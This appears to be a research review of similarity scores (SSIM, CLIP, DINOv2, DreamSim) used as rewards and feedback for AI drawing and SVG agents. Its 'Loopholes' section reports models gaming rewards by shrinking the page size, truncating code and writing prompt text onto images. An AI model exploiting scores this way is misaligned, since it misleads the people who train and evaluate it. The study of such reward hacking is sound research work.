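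Scores are also least informative for rough drawings. In Wang and Simoncelli's test, pictures with equal scores looked alike when the damage was slight and very different when it was severe. Many different drawings, some much better than others, could therefore have an SSIM of 0.449, the reported peak for Gemini's Mona Lisa. But a rough drawing has so much room for improvement that accuracy and appearance can easily improve together. A rising SSIM is probably a good sign while an agent is still covering blank paper with the right tones, and a less reliable one when it starts on the eyes and mouth.

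Ding and colleagues suggest that even the scores that failed their screening could help to monitor quality or adjust settings "in a limited and well-controlled space". An agent drawing with pencil strokes has less freedom than one that controls every pixel, which should protect it from some of the stranger faults. But the webs in the splat experiment appeared when the program had too few marks to work with, so coarse tools can also encourage false detail. An agent rewarded for matching texture might fill a sleeve with hatching instead of drawing its folds. If the target is SSIM, taking away the smudge tool would remove the easiest way to raise the score by blurring, although an agent could still get a similar effect with light, overlapping strokes.

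## Drawing models trained on similarity rewards

Reinforcement learning uses similarity scores to change the drawing model itself, whereas the programs in the previous section changed only the picture. The model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. If the reward is flawed, the model can learn a drawing habit that reflects the flaw, and it keeps that habit after scoring stops.

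### Painters with a learned critic

*Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPIRAL, an agent that paints with a simulated brush. It copied pictures including the Mona Lisa. For each stroke, SPIRAL chose an end point, a control point that bent the stroke into a curve, a brush size, one of ten pressures and a colour. It could also lift the brush and move without painting. It had 20 strokes to paint a face and received its reward only after the last one.

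SPIRAL's reward came from a critic, a second network trained alongside the agent. The critic received pairs of images and learned to distinguish pairs that contained the reference image twice from pairs that contained the reference image and SPIRAL's copy. The reward was higher when the copy was harder to distinguish from the original.

Ganin and colleagues also tried plain pixel distance as the reward, which ranks copies in the same order as RMSE. On handwritten digits, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a larger pixel error than with the critic. On characters from 50 alphabets, they could not get pixel distance to work at all. On photographs of faces, the agent did slightly better than random strokes and then stopped improving.

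The agent rewarded for low pixel error therefore ended up with higher pixel error than the agent trained only to fool a critic. The first agent's score stayed poor, so this isn't proxy over-optimisation. The agent failed to find good drawings by either standard.

Ganin and colleagues prove that pixel distance is one of several mathematically optimal critics for copying a given picture. But it can't separate drawings that are equally far from the target by this measure, even when some are closer in content. In the eight-pixel example, a misplaced line scores the same wherever it lands. Another optimal critic may score a line better when it is nearer the correct position, and so give the agent a direction to move in.

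Johansson's program did well with pixel error, but it could refine a single picture through nearly a million small changes. SPIRAL had to learn a way of painting that worked on new pictures, and its stroke positions were limited to a 32-by-32 grid. Ganin and colleagues also tested a random search, which used a rule to accept or reject each change, on 100 simple 3D scenes. The search failed even after thousands of trials per scene, whereas SPIRAL handled each scene in a single pass.

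Huang, Heng and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the learning problem easier. Their agent describes each stroke with 13 numbers, which set its curve, its colour, and the thickness and transparency of its two ends. A neural network imitates the paint program, so training can calculate how a small change to a stroke would affect the result. The agent paints five strokes at a time, up to 200 for a face, and each batch earns a reward equal to the improvement it makes:

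$$r_t = L_t - L_{t+1}$$

Here $L_t$ is the difference between the canvas and the reference image before the batch, as measured by a learned critic.

With this extra help, pixel distance worked as a reward, but the critic worked better. Paintings by the agent trained with the critic looked more vivid and had richer texture, which the researchers judged by eye. They also had lower pixel error on faces the agent had not trained on. Huang and colleagues conclude that the critic is a better measure of difference. Their result more directly shows that the critic is easier to learn from, because its measured advantage was in pixel error itself.

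*Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* points out that a critic shown both the original and the copy can still just compare pixels to test whether the two are identical. To prevent this, the paper shows the critic half of the copy beside the other half of the original, so that it has to judge whether the halves belong together. Agents trained this way matched the original's content more than its pixels. For example, if a person in a photograph was smiling widely, the agents painted the mouth wider open.

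These agents often painted strokes that temporarily increased the pixel distance, which a keep-best rule based on RMSE would have rejected. Such temporary setbacks aren't always necessary, since agents that the same project trained to seek only the immediate gain in the critic's reward still produced good pictures.

Later work still uses critics to make up for the weaknesses of pixel error. When the painter in *Stroke-based Neural Painting and Stylization with Dynamically Predicted Painting Region* (2023) trained on pixel error alone, it tended to repeat similar coarse strokes, so the researchers added a critic to discourage repetition. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) combines a critic with DINO, the family of vision models that includes DINOv2, to train image generators.

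### SSIM and CLIP as rewards

A student project compared SSIM and CLIP as rewards for a network that had learned to sketch owls from people's quick doodles. The SSIM reward compared each sketch with one fixed drawing of an owl. The CLIP reward measured how confidently CLIP matched a sketch to the words "a sketch of an owl" when the alternatives were a cat, a dog, a bird and a fish. One version gave this reward only for the finished sketch, and another gave it every 25 strokes.

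The students then generated 2,000 sketches with each version, and a held-out image classifier evaluated them. The last column shows variety, measured as the share of human doodles that had a close match among the generated sketches.

| Further training | CLIP confidence | Recognised as owls by the classifier | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 97.7% | 0.254 |
| SSIM | 0.284 | 86.0% | 0.187 |
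| CLIP, finished sketch | 0.585 | 99.1% | 0.156 |
| CLIP, every 25 strokes | 0.644 | 96.4% | 0.244 |

The SSIM sketches picked up the head tilt and body shape of the target drawing, but had chaotic bodies and lacked features such as eyes. Rewarding the finished sketch with CLIP produced clean owl sketches in similar poses. More frequent CLIP rewards produced clean owl sketches with more variety.

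This is weak evidence against SSIM as a score for copying, because the project judged whether the sketches looked like owls in general and did not report whether they came closer to the target drawing. The gain from frequent CLIP rewards is also doubtful. CLIP's confidence rose by 35%, but the held-out classifier recognised slightly fewer owls. In a second comparison with what appear to be the same settings, CLIP's confidence was only 0.389 and the classifier recognised 76.8%. Results may therefore vary as much between runs as between rewards.

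### Four kinds of reward for SVG

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained vision-language models to copy pictures as SVG code. They first trained the models on 1.7 million pictures paired with their code. The models then generated 64 versions of each of 16,000 pictures. A program rendered and scored every version, and training favoured those that scored above the average for their picture.

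The reward is a weighted sum of several terms. The pixel term first rescales both images to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculates

$$R_{\text{img}} = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2,\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the result to between −1 and 1. After the rescaling, the average squared difference equals $2 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the images. The reward before clipping is therefore $2\rho - 1$. Apart from a small constant, $\rho$ is SSIM's structure term calculated over the whole picture at once. This reward ignores overall changes in brightness and contrast, but it still favours smudges. In the eight-pixel example, the grey smear earns 0.31 and the misplaced line earns −1, the lowest possible reward.

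A second pixel term compares outlines. An edge detector traces the edges in both images, and the program thickens and blurs these edges before comparing them. This should help with misplaced lines, because a blurred edge overlaps its target even when a few pixels off, and the overlap grows as the edge moves closer. The program blurs the edges only for the comparison, so the drawing can stay sharp.

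The third kind of reward is DreamSim, an embedding similarity that combines features from DINOv2, CLIP and an open version of CLIP. It also has a variant that compares only edges. The fourth rewards short code:

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\; L_{\text{pred}} - L_{\text{gt}}/2)}{L_{\text{gt}}}\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the length of the model's code and $L_{\text{gt}}$ the length of the original. Code as long as the original earns 0.75, and code at most half as long earns 1.

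#### Pixel distance against DreamSim

Rodriguez and colleagues compared the rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter model on different combinations of them. The table shows all scores multiplied by 100, and MSE is the mean squared error.

| Reward | DINO | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM | MSE (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 92.60 | 17.44 | 78.40 | 7.48 |
| Pixels | 95.85 | 10.90 | 88.25 | 4.77 |
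| Pixels and blurred edges | 95.65 | 10.95 | 88.25 | 4.50 |
| DreamSim | 95.90 | 11.30 | 87.90 | 4.90 |
| DreamSim on edges | 96.00 | 11.35 | 87.90 | 4.85 |
| All rewards | 96.00 | 10.75 | 88.45 | 4.55 |

The differences between the rewards in the table are small, although the paper says that DreamSim alone performs poorly. The pixel reward raised the DINO score almost as much as DreamSim did, and DreamSim reduced the pixel error almost as much as the pixel reward did. Each row gives the best scores from several points in training, measured on the test pictures, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

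The scores may agree because the pictures are mostly logos and icons, where a shape with the right position and colour scores well on every measure. They could differ more on a pencil portrait. The comparison also had no human judges, so it can't show which reward produced the copies people would find closest to the originals.

The scores do disagree on other kinds of picture. The next table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training on the combined reward. The first test set resembles the training pictures, and the other three contain types of picture that neither stage of training included.

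| Test set | MSE | SSIM | DINO | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex logos and icons | 8.60 → 4.01 | 79.40 → 89.18 | 93.00 → 96.31 | 16.58 → 9.74 |
| Emoji | 6.39 → 4.93 | 81.85 → 73.87 | 90.99 → 93.50 | 24.12 → 21.05 |
| Letters | 7.71 → 4.73 | 88.88 → 88.11 | 91.12 → 93.73 | 10.27 → 7.36 |
| Line icons | 6.16 → 7.38 | 88.34 → 81.64 | 85.22 → 90.04 | 13.37 → 12.05 |

On the line icons, both feature-based scores improved while MSE and SSIM got worse. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that a small misalignment of a thin black line on white changes the pixel scores a lot, as in the eight-pixel example. SSIM also fell on the emoji, although the pixel error improved. This could be because emoji have many smooth areas, where SSIM penalises small errors heavily.

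An agent drawing line icons with a keep-best rule might therefore reject a copy under SSIM that it would accept under DINO. The table supports using an embedding score for line icons only if people agree with DINO, and no one asked people to judge the copies.

#### Loopholes

The models also learned three ways to earn rewards without drawing better. In the first, a model set its page size to one unit by one unit. The software rendered the drawing as a tiny image and shrank the reference image to match, so both lost almost all their detail and looked alike. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the size of the reference image.

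The length reward led to another failure. It stays at its maximum for any code less than half as long as the original, so it didn't discourage the model from writing shorter and shorter code, and the drawings eventually became unusable. Giving the length reward a weight of only 0.1 early in training and gradually increasing it solved the problem.

The third loophole appeared when models drew from written prompts and CLIP scored how well the drawings matched. The models wrote the prompt on the picture, which brought the picture's embedding closer to the prompt's. The researchers now remove text before scoring and also score the pictures with a second model.

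Only the last of these exploits depends on how a vision model processes a picture. The others relied on the image size and the code length, so replacing pixel error with DINOv2 similarity would not have prevented them. TryAI's agents could not have used the page-size trick, because the test's software set the size at which images were compared.

### Rewards for individual commands

A single score for a finished drawing doesn't show which commands helped. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, address this by rendering the unfinished SVG after every command. If $F_j$ is the similarity after command $j$, the command earns

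$$\Delta_j = F_j - F_{j-1}$$

Similarity here is the rescaled pixel reward from Rodriguez and colleagues. The changes in similarity add up to the final score minus the score of a blank page. With equal weights, they therefore favour the same finished drawings as a single reward at the end, and differ only in how they distribute the credit.

Kaduri and colleagues give each piece of code credit for later improvements, but the credit shrinks by 10% for every token, or fragment of code, in between. An improvement 20 tokens later counts for only about 12% of its value. This could undervalue preparatory work, such as a dark background that makes sense only once a face covers part of it, but the model performed best with this setting.

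Rewarding individual commands worked better than rewarding only the finished drawing, and combining the two worked best. Human judges also preferred the combined method's drawings. Measuring similarity less often than after every command reduced the benefit. In TryAI's test, by comparison, each SSIM reading covered several steps.

### A map of the errors

*RefineSVG* shows a model where its drawing differs from the reference image. The model writes a first draft of the code, and a program renders it. The model then receives the reference image, its drawing and a coloured map of the differences, side by side. It can correct the code once or return the draft unchanged.

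The program builds the map in four steps:

1. Separate each image into brightness and colour.
2. At every pixel, measure the difference in brightness ($\Delta L$), in colour ($\Delta C$) and in the strength of edges ($\Delta G$).
3. Divide each measurement by its own 99th percentile across the picture, and cap the result at 1.
4. Combine the three and colour the result from black for no difference to red for the largest.

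With $\mathcal{N}$ standing for the scaling in step 3, the value at each pixel is

$$S = \big(0.25\,\mathcal{N}(\Delta L) + 0.35\,\mathcal{N}(\Delta C) + 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\Delta G)\big)^{0.75}$$

The map still compares pixels, but it is more useful to an agent than RMSE for correcting a misplaced line. It marks both of the line's errors, which are in different places, and an agent that can also see both pictures could work out which way to move the line.

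The map's colours are scaled to each picture's own errors, so the worst areas of a nearly perfect drawing can still appear bright. The map shows where the largest errors are but not whether they are worth fixing, which may lead an agent to keep changing good work.

#### Training the model to use the map

The researchers first trained the model on 20,000 of its own flawed drafts, each paired with the correct code, to teach it to make corrections. They left out hopeless drafts and nearly perfect ones, so this stage gave the model little practice in leaving a good drawing alone. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on the corrected version. DINOv2 similarity made up 50% of the reward, pixel error 30% and short code 20%.

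The table compares four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Feedback before the correction | DINO | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is closer) | MSE (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 0.880 | 0.702 | 0.193 | 0.072 |
| Its own drawing | 0.902 | 0.692 | 0.204 | 0.066 |
| Its drawing and a simpler map | 0.910 | 0.703 | 0.192 | 0.064 |
| Its drawing and the full map | 0.921 | 0.711 | 0.189 | 0.060 |

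With only its own drawing as feedback, the model improved on DINO and pixel error but got worse on SSIM and LPIPS. With the full map, it did better than the single-attempt version on all four measures. The map therefore seems to have made revision more reliable, at least for a model trained to use it.

These figures compare separately trained models, not drafts with their corrected versions, so they don't measure the gain from the correction itself. Rewarding only the corrected version also does little to encourage a good first draft. The results provide even less evidence about long revision loops. Training with several rounds of correction but without the prepared examples collapsed early.

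### Why researchers combine rewards

A second reward can offset what a model gains by exploiting the first. In *RefineSVG*, code full of redundant shapes earns less of the length reward, and a tidy picture of the wrong thing scores lower on DINOv2 similarity. *GVR-Coder* (2026), which trains models to draw diagrams, uses the same approach. Rewarding attractive diagrams may encourage a model to leave things out, since simpler diagrams have fewer layout errors, so a second reward favours drawings with about as many elements as the original.

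The weights determine how much of one quality a model can give up for another. *RefineSVG* calculates its pixel reward as $e^{-3\,\text{MSE}}$ and gives it a weight of 0.3. If the MSE rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the total reward falls by about 0.008. A gain of 0.02 in DINOv2 similarity adds 0.01, which more than offsets the drop. The model can therefore earn a higher reward for a drawing with slightly less accurate pixels, and whether that drawing looks better depends on how well the weights match people's preferences.

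Preventing a model from exploiting any single reward is a stronger reason to combine rewards than improving similarity, because the gain in similarity can be small. In the comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, the full combination improved the DINO score by only 0.15 points over the pixel reward alone. Combining rewards doesn't help when they all favor the same mistake, and each added reward can introduce a new way for the model to exploit them, as the length reward did.

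### Training on a score and showing it to a model

A similarity score can be a good training reward and still be poor feedback for a trained model. Training compares many attempts at the same picture, so only the differences between their scores matter. If every attempt scored 0.2 higher, the model would learn the same thing. An agent that sees a single SSIM of 0.40 has nothing to compare it with, so it can't tell whether 0.40 is good for that picture and those tools.

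The number of attempts also differs greatly. Rodriguez and colleagues scored 2,048 drawings in each of 500 training steps, or about a million in total, which is slightly more than Johansson's program needed for one Mona Lisa. With so many attempts, a model can find a trick such as the one-unit page by chance and learn to repeat it without understanding the score. An agent with 22 readings is unlikely to find the same trick by chance, but a capable model that knows how SSIM works could reason, without a million attempts, that blurring might help.

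The loopholes found in training therefore show how a score can be exploited under heavy optimization, but they overstate what an agent is likely to do in a few dozen revisions. The successes don't transfer directly either. GPT-5 drew worse when Liang and colleagues showed it its unfinished canvas, whereas the model in *RefineSVG* had been trained to use the feedback it received. DINOv2 similarity made up half of that model's reward, but the model never saw the score while it was drawing. Its success supports using DINOv2 similarity as part of a training reward, but doesn't show whether telling a model with fixed weights its DINOv2 score would help it revise.

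## DINOv2 similarity and human judgement of likeness

The commenter who wanted to replace SSIM and RMSE in TryAI's test suggested the cosine similarity of DINOv2 embeddings. This score might match human judgement more often about which of two drawings is closer to the original, or it might help an agent work out what to draw next. Several comparisons support the first benefit, although they mostly used finished pictures that nobody was revising. The second benefit has much less support.

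### How DINOv2 learns without labels

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) wanted features that would work for many kinds of picture and many tasks without further training. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on images without captions or category names, then used it to train a series of smaller ones. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), the training set held 142 million images.

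Training uses two networks, a student and a teacher, and repeats these steps:

1. Make several altered views of one photograph. Some are large crops that contain most of it, and others are small crops.
2. Give the teacher only the large crops, and the student all of them.
3. Have each network turn its view into a list of probabilities over a set of categories. The categories have no names, and their meaning emerges during training.
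4. Adjust the student so that its list for one view comes closer to the teacher's list for another.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

*Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026), which applies the method to microscope images, gives the quantity that the student minimises. With $P_t$ for the teacher's probabilities and $P_s$ for the student's, it is

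$$H(P_t, P_s) = -\sum_k P_t^{(k)} \log P_s^{(k)}$$

Suppose there are only two categories and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.55. If it matches the teacher exactly, the loss falls to 0.33, the lowest possible value.

A student network that receives a small crop of a sitter's face has to predict the teacher network's output for nearly the whole portrait. Over millions of photographs, the student learns features that stay stable when the framing changes. The two networks could also match by producing the same output for every photograph, so the training procedure rebalances the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

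DINOv2 also learns about small parts of a picture. It cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one embedding for the whole image and one for each patch. *DecoDINO* (2025) explains that matching crops trains the whole-image embedding. To train the patch embeddings, the procedure hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to predict the teacher's output for those patches.

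### From embeddings to a score

To compare a drawing with its reference image, a program resizes both, runs each through DINOv2 and calculates the cosine between the two whole-image embeddings. In the base-sized version, each embedding has 768 numbers. If the embeddings had only two numbers each, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling the second embedding to (8, 6) wouldn't change the result, because the cosine depends only on direction.

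The program could instead compare the pictures patch by patch. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the embeddings of the patches in position $i$, and there are $P$ patches, the average similarity is

$$S_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{a_i\cdot b_i}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_i\rVert}$$

This version depends more on where things are, but its average can understate a serious local fault, as SSIM's can. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 patches. If 255 match perfectly and the one containing an eye has a similarity of 0.2, the average is 0.997. The 256 separate values would be more useful to an agent, because they form a coarse map of where the copy differs.

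"DINOv2 similarity" therefore covers several scores, which may rank the same drawings differently. The commenter's suggestion most naturally means the whole-image version.

### Which errors the score should tolerate

DINOv2 is trained to produce similar features for different views of the same image, which are cropped, flipped and recoloured, with some also blurred or turned grey. Whole-image similarity should therefore change little when a drawing is slightly off-centre or a little too warm in colour.

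This should help an agent drawing with pencils, because it will rarely match the colours of an old oil painting or place its lines on the exact pixel.

The same tolerance can hide errors that matter in a portrait. A mirror image of the Mona Lisa would look wrong to anyone who knows the painting, but the model learned to ignore flips. Small errors in the proportions of a face could also go unnoticed, and patch similarity might not help much. Sixteen patches across the painting's 53 cm would each cover about 3.3 cm, so an eye one centimetre out of place would be off by less than a third of a patch.

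Blur is the hardest case for DINOv2, because the model learned to give blurred and sharp views of the same photograph similar features. It may still penalise smudges more than SSIM does, since the blur in training is mild and a heavy smudge can remove an eyelid. A simple test would be to make three versions of a good pencil copy, one smudged, one shifted by a few pixels and one mirrored, and measure how much each change lowers the score. People could rank the same four pictures for comparison.

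### What DINOv3 changed

DINOv3, released in 2025, uses a larger model and more images than DINOv2. It also uses a method called Gram anchoring to counter the tendency of different patches' embeddings to become too alike during long training runs. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026), which uses such models on street photographs, describes this method.

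The fault would be serious for a patch-based drawing score. If every patch had almost the same embedding, any part of the copy would match any part of the original, and $S_{\text{patch}}$ would be close to 1 for almost any drawing.

Gram anchoring works with a table of how strongly each patch in an image resembles every other patch. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) defines the entries as dot products between pairs of patch features. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the patch embeddings, the table is $XX^\top$, which has 65,536 entries for 256 patches. Training adds a penalty that grows as the student's table moves away from the table of an earlier, more stable network:

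$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_{\text{student}}X_{\text{student}}^\top - X_{\text{earlier}}X_{\text{earlier}}^\top \rVert^2$$

If the sitter's hands had embeddings similar to each other but unlike the sky's in the earlier network, the student has to preserve that pattern. The embeddings themselves can change, as long as the similarities between them stay about the same.

DINOv3 should therefore improve a map of patch similarities more than it improves a single whole-image score, though better training does not guarantee a better map. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the original DINO developed some spatial structure without a patch-level training objective, and concludes that training on patches does not alone determine which local properties the features preserve. An agent's developer would therefore have to test whether the map detects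 drawing errors such as a crooked mouth.

### Agreement with people on finished pictures

The best-known evidence for embeddings comes from DreamSim, the embedding similarity used as one of the rewards for SVG models. People saw a reference picture with two variations and chose the closer one. DreamSim is a combination of embeddings tuned to predict these choices. On choices held back from the tuning, it agreed with people most often. Untuned DINO and CLIP embeddings also did better than LPIPS, and SSIM was only a little better than chance.

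StarVector, which presents a model that converts images to SVG code, likewise uses a DINO-based score because pixel error proved misleading for such drawings. This fits the results for line icons, where training improved the copies' DINO scores but worsened their SSIM scores.

A pencil copy of an oil painting differs from the original in style even when the drawing is accurate. The fruit-SALAD collection, with pictures of ten kinds of fruit in ten styles, shows that models differ widely in how much weight they give to style and to subject. If a score depends heavily on style, every pencil copy might score low, making it hard to tell good copies from bad ones. Any picture of a seated woman with folded hands might score high if the score depends mostly on subject.

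These comparisons mostly involve pictures with clear differences. In a revision loop, the agent has to compare two versions of the same drawing, which may differ only around the mouth. Two studies collected human judgements inside such loops, but neither tested DINOv2.

### People rewriting their prompts

In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025) asked 20 university students to recreate target images with an image generator. Each student wrote ten successive prompts for each of ten targets, making 2,000 prompts in all. The researchers assigned a different similarity score to each of four groups of five students, who could see the score for half of their targets. Afterwards, the students ranked their ten pictures for each target from most to least similar.

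The researchers measured agreement between the students' rankings and the scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement. They describe values between 0.5 and 0.75 as moderate. The published margins of error match the form of the ICC that measures the reliability of two rankings averaged together, which is always higher than the correlation between them if that correlation is positive and less than 1. If the ICC is $R$ and the two rankings are equally spread out, the correlation $r$ follows from

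$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{R}{2-R}$$

The last column of the table applies this conversion.

| Score | Published ICC | Implied correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.686 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, smaller image representation (B/32) | 0.620 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, larger image representation (L/14) | 0.527 | 0.36 |
| ImageHash | 0.250 | 0.14 |

ImageHash reduces each picture to a short code and counts the differences between codes. It did so poorly that the researchers dropped it from the rest of the analysis. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.52, so it would rank two pictures in the same order as the student about two times in three.

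LPIPS did better than both versions of CLIP here, although CLIP embeddings did better in DreamSim's comparison. This may be because each student's ten pictures all showed roughly the right subject, so the remaining differences were local, and LPIPS compares features at each location. But each score was tested with a different group of five students, so differences between the students and their targets may explain some of the gap.

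Showing the score made no statistically significant difference to how well the students did (p = 0.15) or how quickly they improved (p = 0.87). The students could see both pictures, so they may have had little need for a score. An AI agent with poorer vision might gain more from one. This analysis covered only the 15 students in the three remaining groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

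The students' own rankings show that revision worked. Of their 150 favourite pictures, 44 came from the tenth prompt and 21 from the ninth, when 15 from each would be expected if order made no difference. But the last picture was the favourite only 29% of the time, so keeping the old versions was worthwhile.

### A model that gives corrections in words

*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) had one model, the describer, guide another, the generator, in recreating a target image. Only the describer was shown the target. It wrote instructions for the generator, then compared each attempt with the target and wrote a correction of up to 200 tokens. The loop ended after ten turns, or earlier if the describer accepted the picture. The 140 targets included charts, graphs of functions, geometric figures and photographs.

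Three people rated the pictures that GPT-Image-1.5 generated from GPT-5.2's descriptions, scoring similarity to the target from 0 to 10. They also chose whether the first or the last picture was closer to the target. The table compares their answers with those of three AI judges and with LipSim, a learned similarity score designed to stay stable under small changes. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

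| Compared with people | Correlation of ratings | Same choice of first or last picture | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 54.9% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.41 | 48.9% | −0.01 |
| LipSim | Not measured | 54.9% | 0.06 |
| Another person | 0.48 | 65.2% | 0.29 |

GPT-5.2's ratings followed people's moderately well across many targets, but it agreed with them only 61% of the time about whether revision had helped. Judging revisions is harder because both pictures are attempts at the same target and may be nearly equally good. People agreed with each other on only 65% of these choices, so no judge could be expected to do much better. The three people were also co-authors of the paper, and GPT-5.2 was partly judging the results of its own corrections.

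GPT-5.2 also gave higher ratings than people did, averaging 7.1 compared with 6.0. The gap was 0.6 points for photographs but 2.1 for bar charts, where a misplaced label or a bar of the wrong height matters more. A loop that stops at a fixed rating would therefore stop too early on some kinds of picture.

Hakimov and colleagues left out SSIM, LPIPS, DINO and CLIP because earlier research had found that these measures diverge from human judgement, so their results don't show whether DINOv2 would have beaten LipSim or GPT-5.2. The results do show that a score designed for perceptual similarity can do little better than chance at choosing between two versions of the same picture.

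Revision helped more when the first attempt was poor. When the describer could use only ten tokens per turn, the last picture was better than the first in 64% of cases and worse in 10%. With 200 tokens, the first pictures were much better, and the last was better in only 18% of cases and worse in 32%. These figures are uncertain because they pool three AI judges' ratings, but they agree with the web-page results, in which revision was more likely to make good first drafts worse.

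The corrections varied in quality. For one graph, GPT-5.2 gave the coordinates at which a curve should reach its lowest point. Qwen wrote that an axis label should be "f(x)" instead of "f(x)", which is the same label.

### Gemini with CLIP and DreamSim scores

The closest match to the commenter's proposal is *CannotBeRecreated Dataset*, a set of logs from March 2026 published by the Hugging Face user taesiri. In each run, Gemini 3 Flash writes a prompt to recreate a reference image, and an image generator produces a picture. A program then calculates the picture's CLIP and DreamSim similarity to the reference, with higher values meaning a closer match. Gemini receives the scores and the pictures so far, lists what is wrong and writes another prompt, for ten rounds in all. Gemini's comments mention a target of 0.9.

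The table covers ten runs. The number in brackets is the round that produced the best score.

| Reference image | CLIP: first | CLIP: best | CLIP: final | DreamSim: first | DreamSim: best | DreamSim: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deathbed scene in oils | 0.84 | 0.84 (1) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 (1) | 0.70 |
| Woman sitting on a bed | 0.75 | 0.84 (9) | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.86 (1) | 0.71 |
| Girl with flying fish | 0.79 | 0.90 (5) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 (6) | 0.78 |
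| Four wrapped gifts | 0.92 | 0.92 (1) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 (10) | 0.81 |
| Elf in watercolour | 0.79 | 0.92 (9) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 (9) | 0.88 |
| Koi pond | 0.87 | 0.89 (5) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.86 (3) | 0.63 |
| Ceramic vase | 0.69 | 0.81 (3) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.84 (9) | 0.78 |
| Girl in a wheat field | 0.73 | 0.75 (2) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 (2) | 0.71 |
| Cartoon pig and cat | 0.83 | 0.88 (8) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 (9) | 0.83 |
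| Black trainers | 0.77 | 0.80 (10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 (3) | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

On both scores, nine of the ten runs finished below their best. This is the number expected by chance if the ten rounds in each run were unrelated attempts, because the last round would then be the best one time in ten. The average final score was slightly lower than the average first score. In these runs, giving Gemini two embedding-based scores did not steadily improve even the scores themselves.

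The runs may not be typical. The dataset's name suggests it could be a collection of failures, and a run that reached 0.9 on both scores early might have stopped before the tenth round. There are no matching runs with the scores hidden, so we can't tell from the logs whether Gemini would have done better or worse without them, and nobody rated the pictures.

The logs show how a model can misuse a similarity score. For the deathbed scene, Gemini judged the first scores of 0.84 and 0.80 against a fixed target, called them "quite low" and rewrote the prompt. All the later scores were lower, so the target had led Gemini to treat a relatively good start as a failure.

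Gemini also gave specific explanations for changes that may have been random. In the koi pond run, the third and fourth prompts both asked for a frame that was 90% dark water, with a little wooden decking in the top left corner and grey stones along the bottom. The DreamSim score fell from 0.86 to 0.68. Gemini attributed the drop to the words "opaque" and "murky", although both were in the third prompt too. Image generators can produce quite different pictures from similar prompts, so a single score per prompt can't separate the effect of the wording from chance.

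CLIP and DreamSim also often disagreed, moving in opposite directions in 32 of the 90 changes from one round to the next. Gemini interpreted some of these disagreements as progress in style and a loss of accuracy, or the reverse. That may sometimes have been right, but neither score shows which part of the picture caused the change.

The cartoon run may include an error that lowered either score only slightly. In the reference image, the pig stands on the left and the cat on the right. Gemini reported that the second picture had them the wrong way round, yet it scored 0.87 on CLIP and 0.83 on DreamSim. Two rounds later, Gemini reported that the positions were correct in several of the pictures, but the newest one scored only 0.83 on both. Other details had also changed, so the swap may have affected the scores, but evidently less than the rest of the picture did. A person judging the copy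 might consider the swap more important.

### Choosing a version and choosing the next stroke

A score that agrees with people only moderately well can still help an agent choose between versions. Suppose the agent makes 30 revisions, of which 15 improve the drawing and 15 harm it by the same amount. If it accepts them all, the gains and losses cancel out. If it accepts only revisions that improve the score, and the score is right two times in three, as LPIPS roughly was for the students, it would keep ten good revisions and five bad ones. With a score that is right 55% of the time, it would keep about eight good revisions and seven bad ones, a gain too small to justify much effort.

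DINOv2 similarity might do better than either figure for pencil drawings. In the students' loop and in Gemini's, the generator could change the whole picture every time. A pencil drawing stays mostly the same between looks, so a change in its score reflects the latest strokes more directly. But that change may be very small, particularly in a whole-image score.

Finding the next stroke is harder, because a single DINOv2 score gives no more detail about what is wrong than a single SSIM score does. Trial and error would also be slow. Each better-or-worse result can at most halve the number of possible positions for a stroke, so finding the best of 1,000 would take at least ten tests.

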